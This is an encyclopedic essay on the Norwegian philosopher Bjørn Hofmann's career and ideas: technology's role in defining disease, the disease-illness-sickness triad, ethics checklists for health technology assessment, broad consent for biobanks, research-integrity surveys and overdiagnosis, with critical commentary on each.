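# Bjørn Hofmann: career and work in medical ethics, from disease concepts to bias in medical AI

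## From engineering to the philosophy of medicine, 1989–2002

Bjørn Morten Hofmann (born in Oslo in 1964) is a Norwegian philosopher of medicine who trained as an engineer. He is a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Gjøvik and at the Centre for Medical Ethics at the University of Oslo. In his most cited work, he examines what people mean when they call someone ill, and in much of the rest he examines how medical technology changes that meaning. He has also written on the ethics of health technology assessment (the systematic study of a test, treatment or service to help decide whether to offer or pay for it), on overdiagnosis (diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the person if it had gone undetected) and, more recently, on bias in medical AI.

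Hofmann studied physical electronics and biomedical engineering at Norges Tekniske Høgskole, the technical university in Trondheim that later became part of NTNU, and graduated in 1989. He then worked with medical technology at the county hospital in Lillehammer and with health applications at Telenor Research, part of Norway's main telecommunications company. He studied history of ideas in Oslo in 1991 and philosophy in Tromsø in 1993 and 1994. In 1998 he published *Infusjonsapparatur*, a book on infusion devices, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body.

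In the same year he began a doctoral project on the concept of disease, funded by the Norwegian Research Council, according to the University of Oslo's *About the project*, which dates the finished thesis to 28 February 2002. Sources differ on the name of the degree. The library record lists a "dr. philos." for a thesis made up partly of reprinted articles, while his University of Oslo profile lists a "Ph.D in philosophy of medicine".

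### The technological invention of disease

Hofmann's thesis, *The technological invention of disease* (2002), is about how medical technology shapes the idea of disease. He does not deny that medicine often works the way most people picture it, with instruments and treatments developed in response to diseases that already exist. In slides for a 2019 conference in Bergen, he summarized the thesis in three claims: technology defines the components of disease, it supplies the knowledge of disease, and what doctors can treat becomes disease (Hofmann (2019), *Bruker vi teknologien til beste for folk*). He had already explained the steps, with examples, in an article whose title means "Technology creates disease" (Hofmann (2009), *Teknologi skaper sykdom*).

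The argument starts with what a disease consists of. Textbook definitions refer to cells, bacteria, viruses and molecules, which nobody can observe without equipment. Hofmann's examples are the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach ulcers, urea in kidney failure and DNA in Huntington's disease.

Machines and laboratory tests also provide the signs by which doctors recognise a disease, such as a dip in one part of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or an extra copy of chromosome 21. Once doctors define a disease by such a marker, bringing the marker back to normal becomes a goal of treatment. Hofmann gives the example of tumour size. A cancer team can aim to shrink a tumour even when this won't necessarily make the patient feel healthier, and he thinks the values of health care have then changed.

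New equipment also changes which conditions count as diseases. The ECG led doctors to recognise atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and silent ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart that the person does not feel) as separate diseases. Doctors replaced the diagnosis of dropsy, an old name for swelling, with Bright's disease, then nephritis, then end-stage renal disease. They also split what they had called acute respiratory disease into many infections and chronic conditions.

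The last step is treatment. Hofmann writes that before in vitro fertilisation, nobody discussed whether involuntary childlessness was a disease. Treating children with Ritalin strengthened ADHD's status as a disease. The 2019 slides add the examples of growth hormone for short stature and Viagra for erectile dysfunction.

High blood pressure, which the slides list as a disease based on risk, shows how the steps connect. A cuff and gauge measure the pressure in an artery. Researchers find that people with high readings have more strokes, and doctors agree on a threshold. Because drugs can lower the pressure, doctors have a reason to measure people who have no complaint, and many of them are diagnosed. Doctors would have little reason to measure without the drugs and could not make the diagnosis without the cuff.

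More sensitive instruments increase the number of people who count as diseased. Hofmann cites research on CT scanning for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which found that the number of people with the diagnosis doubled over ten years, although doctors did not treat more people and deaths did not fall. He also cites Album and Westin's finding that doctors and medical students give high prestige to heart and brain diseases that call for advanced technology and quick intervention, and low prestige to mental illness and the ailments of old age. A patient group that wants recognition for its condition therefore has good reason to look for a test.

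The strength of the claim that technology creates disease depends on what "creates" means. *Helicobacter pylori* lived in human stomachs, and ulcers caused pain, long before anyone had a microscope, so the equipment changed how an existing problem was explained and named. The claim is much stronger for short stature or moderately raised blood pressure, where somebody has to choose a cut-off and the existence of a treatment affects the choice. In 2009 Hofmann took a middle position, rejecting both the idea that technology is a fixed outside force acting on society and the idea that it is purely a social construction. In his view, people and their tools shape each other over time. That is plausible, but it means that "technology creates disease" covers several different processes, some much less surprising than others.

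### Disease, illness and sickness

In his most cited paper, Hofmann compares disease, as doctors identify it, with two other ways of looking at ill health, illness and sickness. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Andrew Twaddle in 1968. Seidlein and Salloch (2019), in *BMC Medical Ethics*, quote Twaddle's definitions: disease is "physiological malfunction", independent of what the person feels or what society thinks; illness is a "subjectively interpreted undesirable state of health"; and sickness is "a social identity" that other people define by reference to the person's social activity. Doctors find out about disease by examining and testing. Finding out about illness requires asking the person, and sickness shows in how others treat the person and what they excuse the person from.

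In *On the triad disease, illness and sickness* (2002), Hofmann argued that disease, illness and sickness are three perspectives on human ailment that differ in how people come to know about the ailment and in what it obliges others to do. The distinction is useful when the perspectives conflict.

A woman who feels well may learn at a routine check that she has high blood pressure. She has a disease but no illness, since nothing hurts or stops her doing what she wants. Whether she has any sickness depends on how other people treat her. Her employer will probably still expect her at work, but an insurer may treat her differently. The test result may also make her start to feel like a patient. In *How medical technologies shape the experience of illness*, Hofmann and Svenaeus (2018) count the discovery of risk factors such as high blood pressure among six ways in which technology affects how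 people experience their health.

In myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), a condition of lasting exhaustion, by contrast, the illness is plain to the person who has it, but the disease is disputed. In *Teknologi skaper sykdom* Hofmann mentions patient associations that insist on a viral cause and reject a psychological one. Sickness depends partly on such disputes, because a brain tumour visible on an MRI scan justifies sick leave more readily than muscle and joint pain that doctors know only from the patient's description. Sickness can also occur without illness or disease, as when a traveller who was never infected is in quarantine and stays away from work and other people.

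These mismatches matter because a disease, according to the University of Oslo project page, entitles a person to scientific study, attention from health services, relief from work, financial support, and excuse from some moral obligations to family. A person with illness but no recognised disease can miss out on most of these, while a person with disease but no illness can receive treatment they never felt they needed.

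Lennart Nordenfelt, a Swedish philosopher of health, raised the serious objection. He complained that Twaddle's definition of disease leaves out injuries, disabilities and defects, which also reduce what people can do. More fundamentally, he held that the triad is useful only inside a general theory of health, because one has to know what health is before one can classify the ways of lacking it. The two men could discuss the subject in person in May 2001, when both lectured at a Research Council seminar on the concept of health in Norway. Hofmann took their debate as the starting point for his paper and disagreed with Nordenfelt on the main point, arguing that disease, illness and sickness can exist as concepts without a general theory of health. He added that the variety of perspectives helps to explain why medicine's basic concepts are so hard to define strictly.

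This seems right as a defence of the triad's usefulness, since one can describe the woman with high blood pressure quite accurately without first settling what health is. But part of Nordenfelt's objection still holds. When an official has to decide whether a person with ME should receive sickness benefit, the triad shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't provide a rule for resolving it, which a theory of health would at least be meant to do.

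### Four models of health and disease

Hofmann also thanked Nordenfelt, among others, for comments on his next long treatment of the problem, *Simplified Models of the Relationship Between Health and Disease* (Hofmann, 2005). In it he turned from philosophers' theories to the ideas that doctors, nurses and other health professionals work with. He observed that these professionals had taken little notice of the philosophers' distinctions. They may think they need no such concepts, and many languages lack separate everyday words for illness, sickness and malady. So he examined four simplified models of how health and disease relate.

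In what Hofmann calls the ideal model, health is the absence of disease, so everyone is either healthy or diseased. This division is a problem in practice because clinicians regularly meet people who suffer but in whom they can find nothing to diagnose.

The holistic model deals with those people by setting a higher standard for health, so that a person can be free of disease and still not be healthy. The World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental, and social wellbeing" is an example. Hofmann associates this model with health promotion, rehabilitation and much of primary care. Its weakness is that it classifies a great many people as unhealthy whom doctors cannot help.

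Under the medical model, a condition counts as a disease only if a doctor can detect it by accepted methods or match it to an agreed set of symptoms; feeling bad is not enough. Hofmann thinks this model appeals strongly to most health professionals because their training and practice are largely about those criteria. He also points out that the medical and holistic models allow exactly the same combinations (a person may be healthy, diseased or neither) and differ only in which concept they put first. Most professionals nevertheless regard the two as incompatible.

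None of these models allows a person to be healthy and diseased at once. Hofmann's example is someone with a true positive genetic test and no symptoms. His disjunctive model allows for this case by treating health and disease as opposed but partly independent, so having one makes the other unlikely without ruling it out.

| Model | Can a person be neither healthy nor diseased? | Can a person be both? | Which concept comes first? |
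|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | No | No | Usually disease |
| Holistic | Yes | No | Health |
| Medical | Yes | No | Disease |
| Disjunctive | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Hofmann grants that there are good theoretical arguments for treating illness, rather than disease, as the opposite of health. He keeps to disease because professionals use that concept to mark the limits of their job, knowing they cannot help with everything people experience as illness. Switching to illness would not resolve the puzzle either, because hard cases would remain. Shyness or a general dissatisfaction with life might count as illness, yet most professionals would call the person healthy.

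In the rest of the paper, Hofmann looks for a reason to put one concept first in the disjunctive model and does not find one. Some of the differences he finds connect with the thesis. Diseases have causes and a classification, and health has neither in the same sense. Disease calls for action, and people use technology far more against disease than for health. Hofmann also notes that a growing preoccupation with risk tends to displace the concept of health altogether, leaving people who only have more or fewer risk factors.

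Hofmann did not interview anyone for the paper, so its remarks about what "most" professionals think rest on his reading of the literature and on how familiar the examples sound. His practical conclusion depends at least partly on these remarks, though the logic of the models does not. He concluded that professionals switch between models according to the situation, so a doctor and a patient, or the same doctor on two occasions, may mean different things by "disease". He later supplied some of the missing evidence with a survey of what makes some diseases seem more typical than others.

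### Is there a technological imperative?

The thesis raises an awkward question about responsibility. If technology shapes even the goals of medicine, perhaps nobody is in charge of it. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had described technology as autonomous, and others had compared its spread through health care to a cancer. The idea is usually called the technological imperative, meaning that once a technology exists, people feel bound to use it whether or not it helps.

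Hofmann took this up in another 2002 paper, *Is there a technological imperative in health care?* He argued that there is not, at least in the sense that matters most to him, where the imperative is supposed to reduce people's responsibility for what they do. In his account, people remain responsible whenever they develop, produce, advertise, assess, introduce, use or get rid of a technology. New possibilities add to their responsibilities. For example, once ventilators existed, doctors had to decide whether to switch them off. Hofmann argued that technology does bring a moral imperative, in particular a duty to assess it properly.

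Hofmann accepted that the pressure is real. *Teknologi skaper sykdom* describes how one intervention leads to the next without anyone asking about the purpose, and points to heated debates over the cancer drug Herceptin and over proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment. In such debates people move from "this can be done" to "this should be done", which Hofmann treats as the old mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Unless one believes in ghosts inside the machinery, he says, the pressure must have rational explanations. He looks for some of them in the way people attach value to technology, for example because of the status it gives its users.

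This answer is in some tension with the thesis. If instruments influence what people count as a disease and what they want from treatment, they also influence the people doing the assessment. A committee that measures a new drug by its effect on a laboratory marker has already accepted part of what it is supposed to judge. Hofmann kept returning to this problem. In *When means become ends* (2006), he examined the claim that technology has changed from a means into an end in itself, and in his 2019 slides he warned that if people fail to steer technology by their own goals, it will steer those goals. The two positions are compatible only if people can notice the influence and correct for it. An assessment that measures only whether a technology works would be poorly suited to revealing that influence, and from 2002 Hofmann worked on how to bring moral questions into health technology assessment.

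## Ethics for health technology assessment and research, from 2002

In a health technology assessment (HTA), an agency collects the studies of a drug, scanner or operation, judges how reliable they are, and reports on benefit, harm and cost. People in the field had discussed ethics since HTA began, but Hofmann (2005) observed in *Toward a procedure for integrating moral issues in health technology assessment* that covering moral issues was still not standard, and that those who did so used very different approaches.

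Hofmann, Cleemput and colleagues (2014) wrote that people still saw HTA as a scientific activity and contrasted it with value judgments, which they considered arbitrary. With a panel of HTA experts that included ethicists, the researchers searched the assessment process for hidden value judgments and found many. An agency makes such a judgment, even if no one records it, when it assesses one drug before another or counts survival but not pain.

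Hofmann had direct experience of this work as a researcher at the Norwegian Knowledge Centre for the Health Services until 2013. Accounts differ on whether he started there in 2002 or 2004, and on which of his two professorships is the main one. His staff profile at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), *Bjørn Morten Hofmann*, lists the Oslo post as adjunct, while a Brocher Foundation profile, *Bjørn Hofmann*, lists the Gjøvik post as adjunct. The university college he worked for in Gjøvik later became part of NTNU.

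The University of Oslo also lists several public appointments. From 2009 to 2011, Hofmann belonged to an expert group of the United Nations committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). The group considered when a health problem can be attributed to radiation, which is hard to settle because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. From 2010 to 2014, he sat on Norway's national board for preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the testing of embryos for inherited conditions before transfer to the womb.

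### Thirty-three questions

Hofmann's 2005 procedure is essentially a checklist of 33 questions about general moral issues, the people with a stake in the technology, the technology itself, the methods of the studies, and the assessment process. An assessor needs no training in philosophy to use it. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's report on the method, *Ethics in Health Technology Assessments (HTA)*, sets out six steps. The assessor first identifies the moral challenges, then the people and groups involved, and then the questions that matter for the case. Much of the material for the answers comes from published literature.

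Hofmann applied the questions to bariatric surgery (operations on the stomach or gut for weight loss) in young patients. For *Bariatric surgery for obese children and adolescents*, he searched eight databases and library collections in medicine, psychology and bioethics, combining words for obesity and youth with words such as "assent", "parental" and "discrimination".

Suppose an agency has to advise on such operations for thirteen-year-olds. The general moral questions here concern harm and autonomy. A surgeon would operate on a healthy stomach, and the patient is probably too young to give valid consent, so the parents decide. The assessor then considers the interests involved. Surgeons and equipment makers gain from the operation, and the parents' interests may differ from the child's.

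One question about the technology is whether it has symbolic value. Operating on a child for obesity presents the condition as a fault in the child's body, though the family's income or the food sold near the school may have contributed as much. One question about method is whether the people studied resemble those who would be treated. Results from adults would be a weak guide to the effects on a child who is still growing. The assessor also has to consider the consequences of the assessment, since a favourable report could make the operation routine.

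Hofmann's review is meant to tell decision makers which values and arguments are at stake. He deliberately gives the agency no verdict or specific recommendations, and he does not adopt a particular ethical framework.

He drew the questions from several moral theories instead of applying one. One reason for doing so is that a public agency has no mandate to choose between moral theories. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its total good and bad effects, may disagree about the surgery with people who believe in strict duties towards children. A list of questions is also practical, because non-philosophers can use it and countries with different moral traditions can answer it differently.

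But a list of questions includes no method for weighing the answers. Two assessors could agree that the surgery relieves suffering, that nobody knows its effects after forty years and that the child cannot consent, and still reach opposite conclusions. Assessors also make a value judgment when they choose which questions are relevant.

*Ethical issues in autologous stem cell transplantation (ASCT) in advanced breast cancer*, a review by other researchers, answers Hofmann's 33 questions one by one. The researchers chose not to summarise the answers by theme, to keep the results transparent. Readers can check every step but have to weigh the answers themselves. Scott, Bond and colleagues, including Hofmann, acknowledged in *Quality Assessment of Ethics Analyses for Health Technology Assessment* (2016) that people generally regard ethics analysis in HTA as methodologically underdeveloped.

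Later versions deal with this only in part. Hofmann, Sigrid Droste, Wija Oortwijn and others revised the method, which they called the Socratic approach, and grouped the 33 questions under seven basic ones. This makes the list easier to handle but doesn't add a rule for weighing the answers. *Framework for Systematic Identification of Ethical Aspects of Healthcare Technologies*, a Swedish HTA agency's alternative, has twelve items and ends with an overall summary. The Swedish team also fitted it to the country's health care law, so assessors there have at least some agreed norms to compare the answers with.

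Hofmann goes beyond asking questions when his audience has to make a decision. In *Forskningsetisk refleksjon* (2025), slides for research ethics committees, he asks members to establish the facts, consider how large the risks and benefits are and for whom, and then weigh them in group discussion to reach an overall assessment. This difference seems reasonable, because a committee must approve or reject a project, while an agency that only advises can stop at the questions.

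### Values in the evidence

International networks did much to spread the method. In 2005 Hofmann joined the ethics working group of INAHTA, the international network of HTA agencies. INAHTA had set up the group, with people from sixteen agencies in eleven countries, after surveying its members. In 2006 he was in the working group that wrote the ethics part of a "core model" for EUnetHTA, the European network. The model is a template that helps one country reuse another's assessment, and its ethics part adopted his question-based approach.

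From 2013 to 2015 he was a partner in INTEGRATE-HTA, a European project on complex technologies that included universities in Bremen, Sheffield and Munich. Complexity is a problem for ethics as well as for statistics, because the effects of a complex service can depend on who provides it and where. In *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* (2016), Kristin Bakke Lysdahl, Hofmann and others compared methods of ethical analysis for such cases. They took earlier uses of the Socratic approach, on bariatric surgery, stem cell transplantation and welfare technology, as a sign that it is feasible for complex interventions. Those uses indicate that assessors can complete the analysis, but not that it led to better decisions, which is harder to test.

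VALIDATE, a European training project that ran from 2018 to 2021, addressed the evidence used in health technology assessment. Hofmann co-wrote its main paper, *Integrating Empirical Analysis and Normative Inquiry in Health Technology Assessment* (2022), with Gert Jan van der Wilt, Bart Bloemen, John Grin, Iñaki Gutiérrez-Ibarluzea, Laura Sampietro-Colom, Pietro Refolo, Dario Sacchini, Lars Sandman and Wija Oortwijn. The paper recommends that assessors begin by identifying the stakeholders and how each of them defines the problem, which puts ethics before the collection of evidence instead of in a chapter at the end.

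The reasoning is that a finding's relevance depends on how someone defines the problem, and such definitions contain values. A trial that measures weight is what the agency needs if the problem with childhood obesity is the child's weight, but it is barely relevant if the problem is bullying or the price of decent food. In *The VALIDATE Handbook*, to which Hofmann contributed, Bloemen, Oortwijn and colleagues say more generally that evidence is not value-free and that facts and values are intertwined.

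As a claim about relevance, this is hard to dispute but easy to overstate. If a trial finds that the teenagers who had surgery lost 30 kilograms more than the others, that number is the same for every reader. Values influenced the decision to measure kilograms, the length of the study and how large a difference would be considered worthwhile.

Starting from the stakeholders also partly answers a worry that Hofmann's thesis left unresolved, that people who assess a technology may already have absorbed its goals. Someone who defines the problem differently can point this out. The method will reveal much less when everyone involved has absorbed the same goals.

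### Consent to research nobody has planned yet

Hofmann also worked on research ethics in these years. In 2009 he edited *The Ethics of Research Biobanking* with Jan Helge Solbakk and Søren Holm, who has remained one of his most regular collaborators. A biobank stores blood, tissue or other samples for research, often with health data about the donors. Scientists may want to use a sample decades later for a study that nobody foresaw when the donor consented.

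One popular solution is broad consent, where donors agree once to future studies whose details are still unknown. Mats Hansson, Gert Helgesson and colleagues had defended it, arguing that the research is valuable, the risk is low, many countries already allow it, and respecting people's autonomy means letting them agree if they wish. They required safe handling of personal information, a right to withdraw, and approval of new studies by an ethics board.

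In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), Hofmann argued that these conditions are either too strict to allow any biobank research or too weak to protect anyone. The main danger to donors comes from information, and nobody can design safeguards against unforeseen uses. For example, investigators looking for the killer of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh used a sample from a biobank that existed for medical diagnosis. A right to withdraw means little to people who don't know they are taking part, or whose data researchers in several countries already hold. Telling every donor about every new study would solve that, but researchers who did so could just as well ask for fresh consent.

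Hofmann illustrated the third condition with a Norwegian study of type 1 diabetes that began in 2001. The study tested newborns for risk genes and told the parents the results. Families of children with the genes were to send in monthly stool samples for three years, and the researchers planned to follow the children for fifteen years. A regional ethics committee approved the project, but after parents raised concerns, it was found to break Norwegian rules on genetic testing. The committee had not considered the information risks controversial, although the researchers had.

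Hofmann also thought that Hansson's group confused autonomy with liberty. A person is free to sign anything, but an autonomous choice requires some understanding of what one is choosing. The group said that blanket consent, which has no limits, would respect autonomy even more than broad consent, but rejected it because it might harm society. Hofmann thought this was inconsistent and asked why the same kind of reason could not limit broad consent.

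Hofmann also argued against the group's proposal to take samples that donors gave for one type of research and reuse them in another without asking again. He asked whether, if the group agreed to give £900 to cancer research, someone could take £9,000 from the group's account because the group evidently liked the cause.

Hofmann himself says that a strict reading of the three conditions would rule out all biobank research, along with any other research where nobody can guarantee the security of information. One possible reply is that the conditions are precautions, which only have to make harm unlikely. In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) argue that because the risk is mainly about information, researchers can explain that type of risk to donors without knowing what the future studies will be. In *Evaluating models of consent in changing health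 research environments*, Wiertz and Boldt (2022) suggest that regularly informing the public about current research and letting donors opt out might meet Hofmann's objection.

Rule-makers have mostly taken the opposite position to Hofmann's. According to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025), the United States changed its rules in 2018 to permit broad consent for later research on identifiable samples and data, and researchers in the European Union regularly use broad consent.

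Hofmann did not want to stop biobanks. He proposed that donors give an "authorisation", and admitted that banning broad consent while allowing broad authorisation might look ludicrous. His reason was that the word "consent" makes people think they have settled the ethical questions. He returned to the idea in *From consent to authorization* (2024), which builds on proposals by the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason and on his own work from 2009. A "conditioned authorization" would have to specify:

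- who owns the material, who has access to it and who profits from it
- the possible risks and benefits
- how researchers may link it to other information
- what has to happen before a new study can begin
- what follows if somebody breaks the terms

The last item, a plan for who is responsible and how donors receive compensation after a breach, matters more than the dispute about the word. Broad consent with a good description of risks, ethics review and a right to withdraw would already cover much of the list, but the three conditions of Hansson's group do not include such a plan.

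### Ten years of asking about misconduct

With Holm and the statistician Magne Thoresen, Hofmann studied dishonesty in research at the University of Oslo's medical faculty. For *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* (2023), they gave an anonymous questionnaire to first-year PhD candidates on compulsory methodology courses in 2010 and every year from 2014 to 2020. They also sent it to people who had received their PhDs in 2019. Both groups answered questions about what they knew, believed and had done, and the PhD graduates also answered questions about their research groups.

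| | First-year candidates, 2010–20 | Finished PhDs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 536 of 752 | 94 of 186 |
| Admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | 1.1% | None |
| Felt pressure to do one of these | 1.5% | None |
| Felt unethical pressure over authorship | 12.8% (past 12 months) | 26.6% (whole fellowship) |
| General attitude score (6 to 30, higher is better) | 26.86 | 27.80 |

The figures for serious misconduct are low. An international meta-analysis cited in the paper estimated that 2.9% of researchers had committed it. No finished PhDs admitted to it, but this is weak evidence of improvement, since at a rate of 1.1%, 94 replies would include only about one admission. People also under-report their own misconduct, even anonymously, and the most honest may be the most likely to reply.

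Pressure over who appears as an author was much more common. The two percentages cover different lengths of time, so the larger one does not mean that pressure grew. *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine* (Hofmann, Jensen and colleagues, 2020), which reports an earlier survey in Stockholm, Oslo and Odense, also found problems with authorship. Up to a third of PhD students said they had added an author who had not earned authorship. Helgesson, whose defence of broad consent Hofmann had attacked, was a co-author of the paper.

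Attitudes in Oslo were mostly sound, except towards trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a discovery. On a scale from 1 to 5, first-year candidates averaged 3.80 in agreeing that this is never appropriate, and the 2019 PhDs averaged 4.15. Of those PhDs, 52.8% saw nothing wrong with at least one practice that breaks accepted norms.

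Little changed overall during the decade. Courses on research ethics were compulsory throughout, yet only 28.8% of the candidates said they knew their department's written policies. Because the replies were anonymous, the team could follow the faculty but not see whether individuals changed during their PhDs. The difference of about one point in attitude score could come from training, experience, or who finishes a doctorate and answers the email.

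Hofmann and colleagues concluded that courses are necessary but not enough, because supervisors and local habits can undo their effect. Most of the 2019 PhDs spoke well of their supervisors, but about one in ten agreed that their group had not promoted integrity, and slightly more did not know whom to ask about it. Hofmann and colleagues recommended training supervisors and research leaders too. Their survey did not test whether that would work, and they called for more research to compare the influence of senior colleagues with that of courses.

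## Overdiagnosis and unnecessary imaging, from 2014

In 2014 Hofmann went to the Dartmouth Institute for Health Policy and Clinical Practice in New Hampshire on a Harkness Fellowship from the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. He planned to compare breast cancer screening in the United States and Norway, but while there he turned to the overuse of medicine in general. In his 2025 account, *Avoiding medical overactivity as a strategy for improving the health care system*, he gives much of the credit to two mentors. Glyn Elwyn led a group working on shared decision making, in which doctor and patient discuss the likely benefits and harms of a test or treatment and choose together. Hofmann had written a good deal about consent but calls himself a novice in shared decision making. H. Gilbert Welch, who had studied overdiagnosis for many years, was interested in new diagnostic tests,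 including their safety and economic impact.

### Better tests, less reliable answers

The first result was a *BMJ* article, *Too much technology* (Hofmann, 2015), which described a self-reinforcing cycle. A new scanner shows finer detail, so doctors find more cases of a disease, including milder ones. Patients with mild cases do well after treatment, which makes both the scanner and the treatment look successful. Doctors then scan more people and study the images more closely, and manufacturers have a reason to build an even more sensitive machine. One of his examples is small thyroid cancers, which doctors now find and remove more often, although finding them by chance on a CT or MRI scan does not reduce symptoms or deaths.

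Hospitals add to the pressure by using the latest equipment to compete for patients and specialists. Patients may think a doctor who doesn't order a scan doesn't care. The media report on people who are angry that they missed out on a test, while people who had unnecessary treatment are happy because they believe it saved them.

Hofmann also showed with arithmetic that a better test can give less reliable positive results. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it. If half of the people who take it have the disease, a positive result is right 80% of the time. An improved test raises both figures to 95%, but doctors use it on healthier people, of whom only one in 100 has the disease. Among 10,000 of them, the test finds 95 of the 100 with the disease and gives a false alarm to 495 of the other 9,900, so a positive result is right only 16%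 of the time.

The new test is still better. In the same healthy group, a positive result from the old test would have been right only about 4% of the time. The harm comes from testing people who are unlikely to be ill, and Hofmann claims that better instruments encourage doctors to do this.

### What overdiagnosis is

In overdiagnosis, a test correctly finds an abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death. A false alarm, by contrast, is a mistaken result that further tests can usually correct.

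Suppose two towns each have 10,000 women with the same risk of breast cancer, but only one offers screening. Researchers follow all the women for life. In the town without screening, doctors diagnose 100 women with breast cancer and 20 of them die of it. In the town with screening, doctors diagnose 115 women and 15 die. Screening has saved five lives, but 15 women have had a diagnosis, and probably treatment, that they did not need. That is three overdiagnosed women for each life saved. Carter (2017) cites this ratio in *Overdiagnosis* as a conservative estimate for mammography.

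Researchers can count the 15 overdiagnosed women by comparing the towns, but nobody can tell which of the 115 women they are. After treatment, a woman whose cancer would have killed her looks the same as a woman whose cancer would have stayed harmless. Hofmann wrote that one would have to be prophetic to observe overdiagnosis in an individual. Of the 100 survivors in the screened town, screening saved five, 80 would have survived a later diagnosis, and 15 were never in danger. All 100 can believe that the test saved them, which researchers call the popularity paradox.

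Real studies rarely have two identical populations or a lifetime of follow-up, and researchers disagree about definitions and measures. *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* reports estimates ranging from 0% to over 50%.

### How a useless test can look successful

Suppose that the screening saves nobody, so 20 women die in each town. Without screening, 80 of the 100 diagnosed women survive. With screening, 95 of 115 survive, which raises the survival rate from 80% to about 83%. The rate improves only because the 15 women with harmless cancers now count as survivors.

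In their 2017 *BMJ* article *New diagnostic tests*, Hofmann and Welch described how testing produces misleading feedback. Testing makes a disease look more common, so people worry and ask for more tests. It also detects more mild cases, so the average diagnosed patient does better than before. The people tested are nearly always pleased. Most get a negative result and feel reassured, those with a false positive are relieved when they learn of the error, and those who are overdiagnosed think they have benefited.

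They examined four new technologies, which they picked from a business database partly because investors were interested in them:

- **Immunosignatures.** A laboratory looks for disease in the pattern of a person's antibodies. The initial work used blood from ten patients with each of twelve diseases. Reported false alarm rates were only 1–2%, but they came from healthy volunteers, many of them university students.
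- **Breath tests for lung cancer.** Studies reported that these found between 51% and 100% of cancers, with false alarm rates anywhere from 0% to 83%.
- **Skin patches that monitor vital signs.** In a randomised trial of a related technology, continuous monitoring of one measurement in heart failure patients went with three times as many clinic visits and more hospital admissions.
- **Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease.** False alarm rates were 10–30%, and at the time doctors could do little about a correct positive result.

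Researchers had tried several of these tests on people who were plainly ill or plainly well, but it is much harder to tell who will fall ill among people at similar risk. Hofmann and Welch chose the four cases for their novelty and commercial appeal, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is among new tests.

They wrote that regulators should ideally approve a test only after a randomised trial had shown that it improved something patients care about. They expected such trials to be rare, since they need many participants and long follow-up. Where patients pay part of the cost, they suggested including the expected cost of follow-up tests in the price, so that a $100 test that leads to a $2,000 test one time in ten would be priced at $300. But they put most of their hope in clinicians, who should reserve new tests for people at high risk, ask beforehand what they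 would do differently after a positive result, and not test if the answer is "nothing".

### Disputes over the definition

In 2016 Wieteke van Dijk and colleagues argued that social values lead to both overdiagnosis and medicalisation, the spread of medicine into areas not previously considered medical. For instance, the threshold for high blood pressure depends on how much risk people will accept. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, agreed that fear of disease affects how much overdiagnosis a society accepts, but he thought van Dijk's group had not shown that overdiagnosis itself is a social construction. He argued that moving a threshold trades false positives against false negatives, while overdiagnosis concerns correct results. He also objected to the group's claim that medicalisation follows from overdiagnosis "in the doctor's office". Nobody can observe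 overdiagnosis there, and an overdiagnosed condition, such as a bowel polyp, is already a medical matter.

His point about thresholds works well for scans, where a radiologist must decide whether to report a doubtful shadow and a biopsy can show that the decision was wrong. It is weaker for high blood pressure, because the threshold is part of the definition. When a committee lowers the threshold, more people correctly receive the diagnosis, including some whose blood pressure would never have harmed them. Hofmann later moved closer to van Dijk's view. *Medisinsk overaktivitet* (Hofmann, 2025), an essay on medical overactivity, lists lower thresholds for hypertension and diabetes among the routes to overdiagnosis.

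Stacy Carter, an Australian health ethics researcher, commented separately on the same article. She accepted that overdiagnosis has social causes but found the evidence thin. Van Dijk's group had concluded that intellectual disability was not overdiagnosed in the Netherlands because the rate of diagnosis had not risen. Carter replied that a stable rate could still be too high or too low, and that one has to find out whether people benefit from the diagnosis. On her definition, overdiagnosis occurs when professionals accept a diagnosis as correct but the label, or the treatment that follows, does more harm than good. Besides harmless abnormalities, this could include a condition that causes mild symptoms, if treating it is worse.

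In the 2019 paper *Back to basics*, Hofmann rejected the idea that the definition of overdiagnosis should include treatment results. He traced overdiagnosis to two kinds of uncertainty about the future. Development uncertainty is about whether an indicator, such as a risk factor or a blood marker, will lead to disease. Progression uncertainty remains even after the best available test has confirmed what doctors call a disease. For example, a low-grade tumour confined to the prostate has only about an 18% chance of progressing to manifest disease or suffering over 20 years or more.

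Hofmann's preferred solution was to reserve the word "diagnosis" for findings that doctors can reliably connect to manifest disease and suffering. Any other finding would be called an "indicator finding", or perhaps an "indico". He admitted that much of what doctors now call diagnosis would then be overdiagnosis. The new word might spare some people unnecessary fear, but the man with the prostate tumour would still have to decide whether to have it treated, and Hofmann acknowledged that people would still need to be informed about their chances.

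The 2019 paper also conflicts with what Hofmann wrote with Welch in 2017. They warned that a test that detects Alzheimer's disease ten years early would cause overdiagnosis, because many people would die of something else first. In 2019 Hofmann held that a person who dies in a car crash before a detected condition causes trouble was not overdiagnosed. This difference could considerably change estimates of overdiagnosis in old age, when other causes of death are common.

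In *Getting personal on overdiagnosis* (2018), Hofmann asked how to define and estimate overdiagnosis for one person, since people need this information to give valid consent to a test. He took the question further in a 2021 article with the Canadian bioethicist Lynette Reid, the Australian philosopher Wendy Rogers and Carter. Hofmann had earlier criticised a definition by Rogers and Yishai Mintzker, and they had replied in *Response to Bjorn Hofmann* (2017). The four co-authors now agreed that a definition has to take into account the perspectives of the person, the professional and the population.

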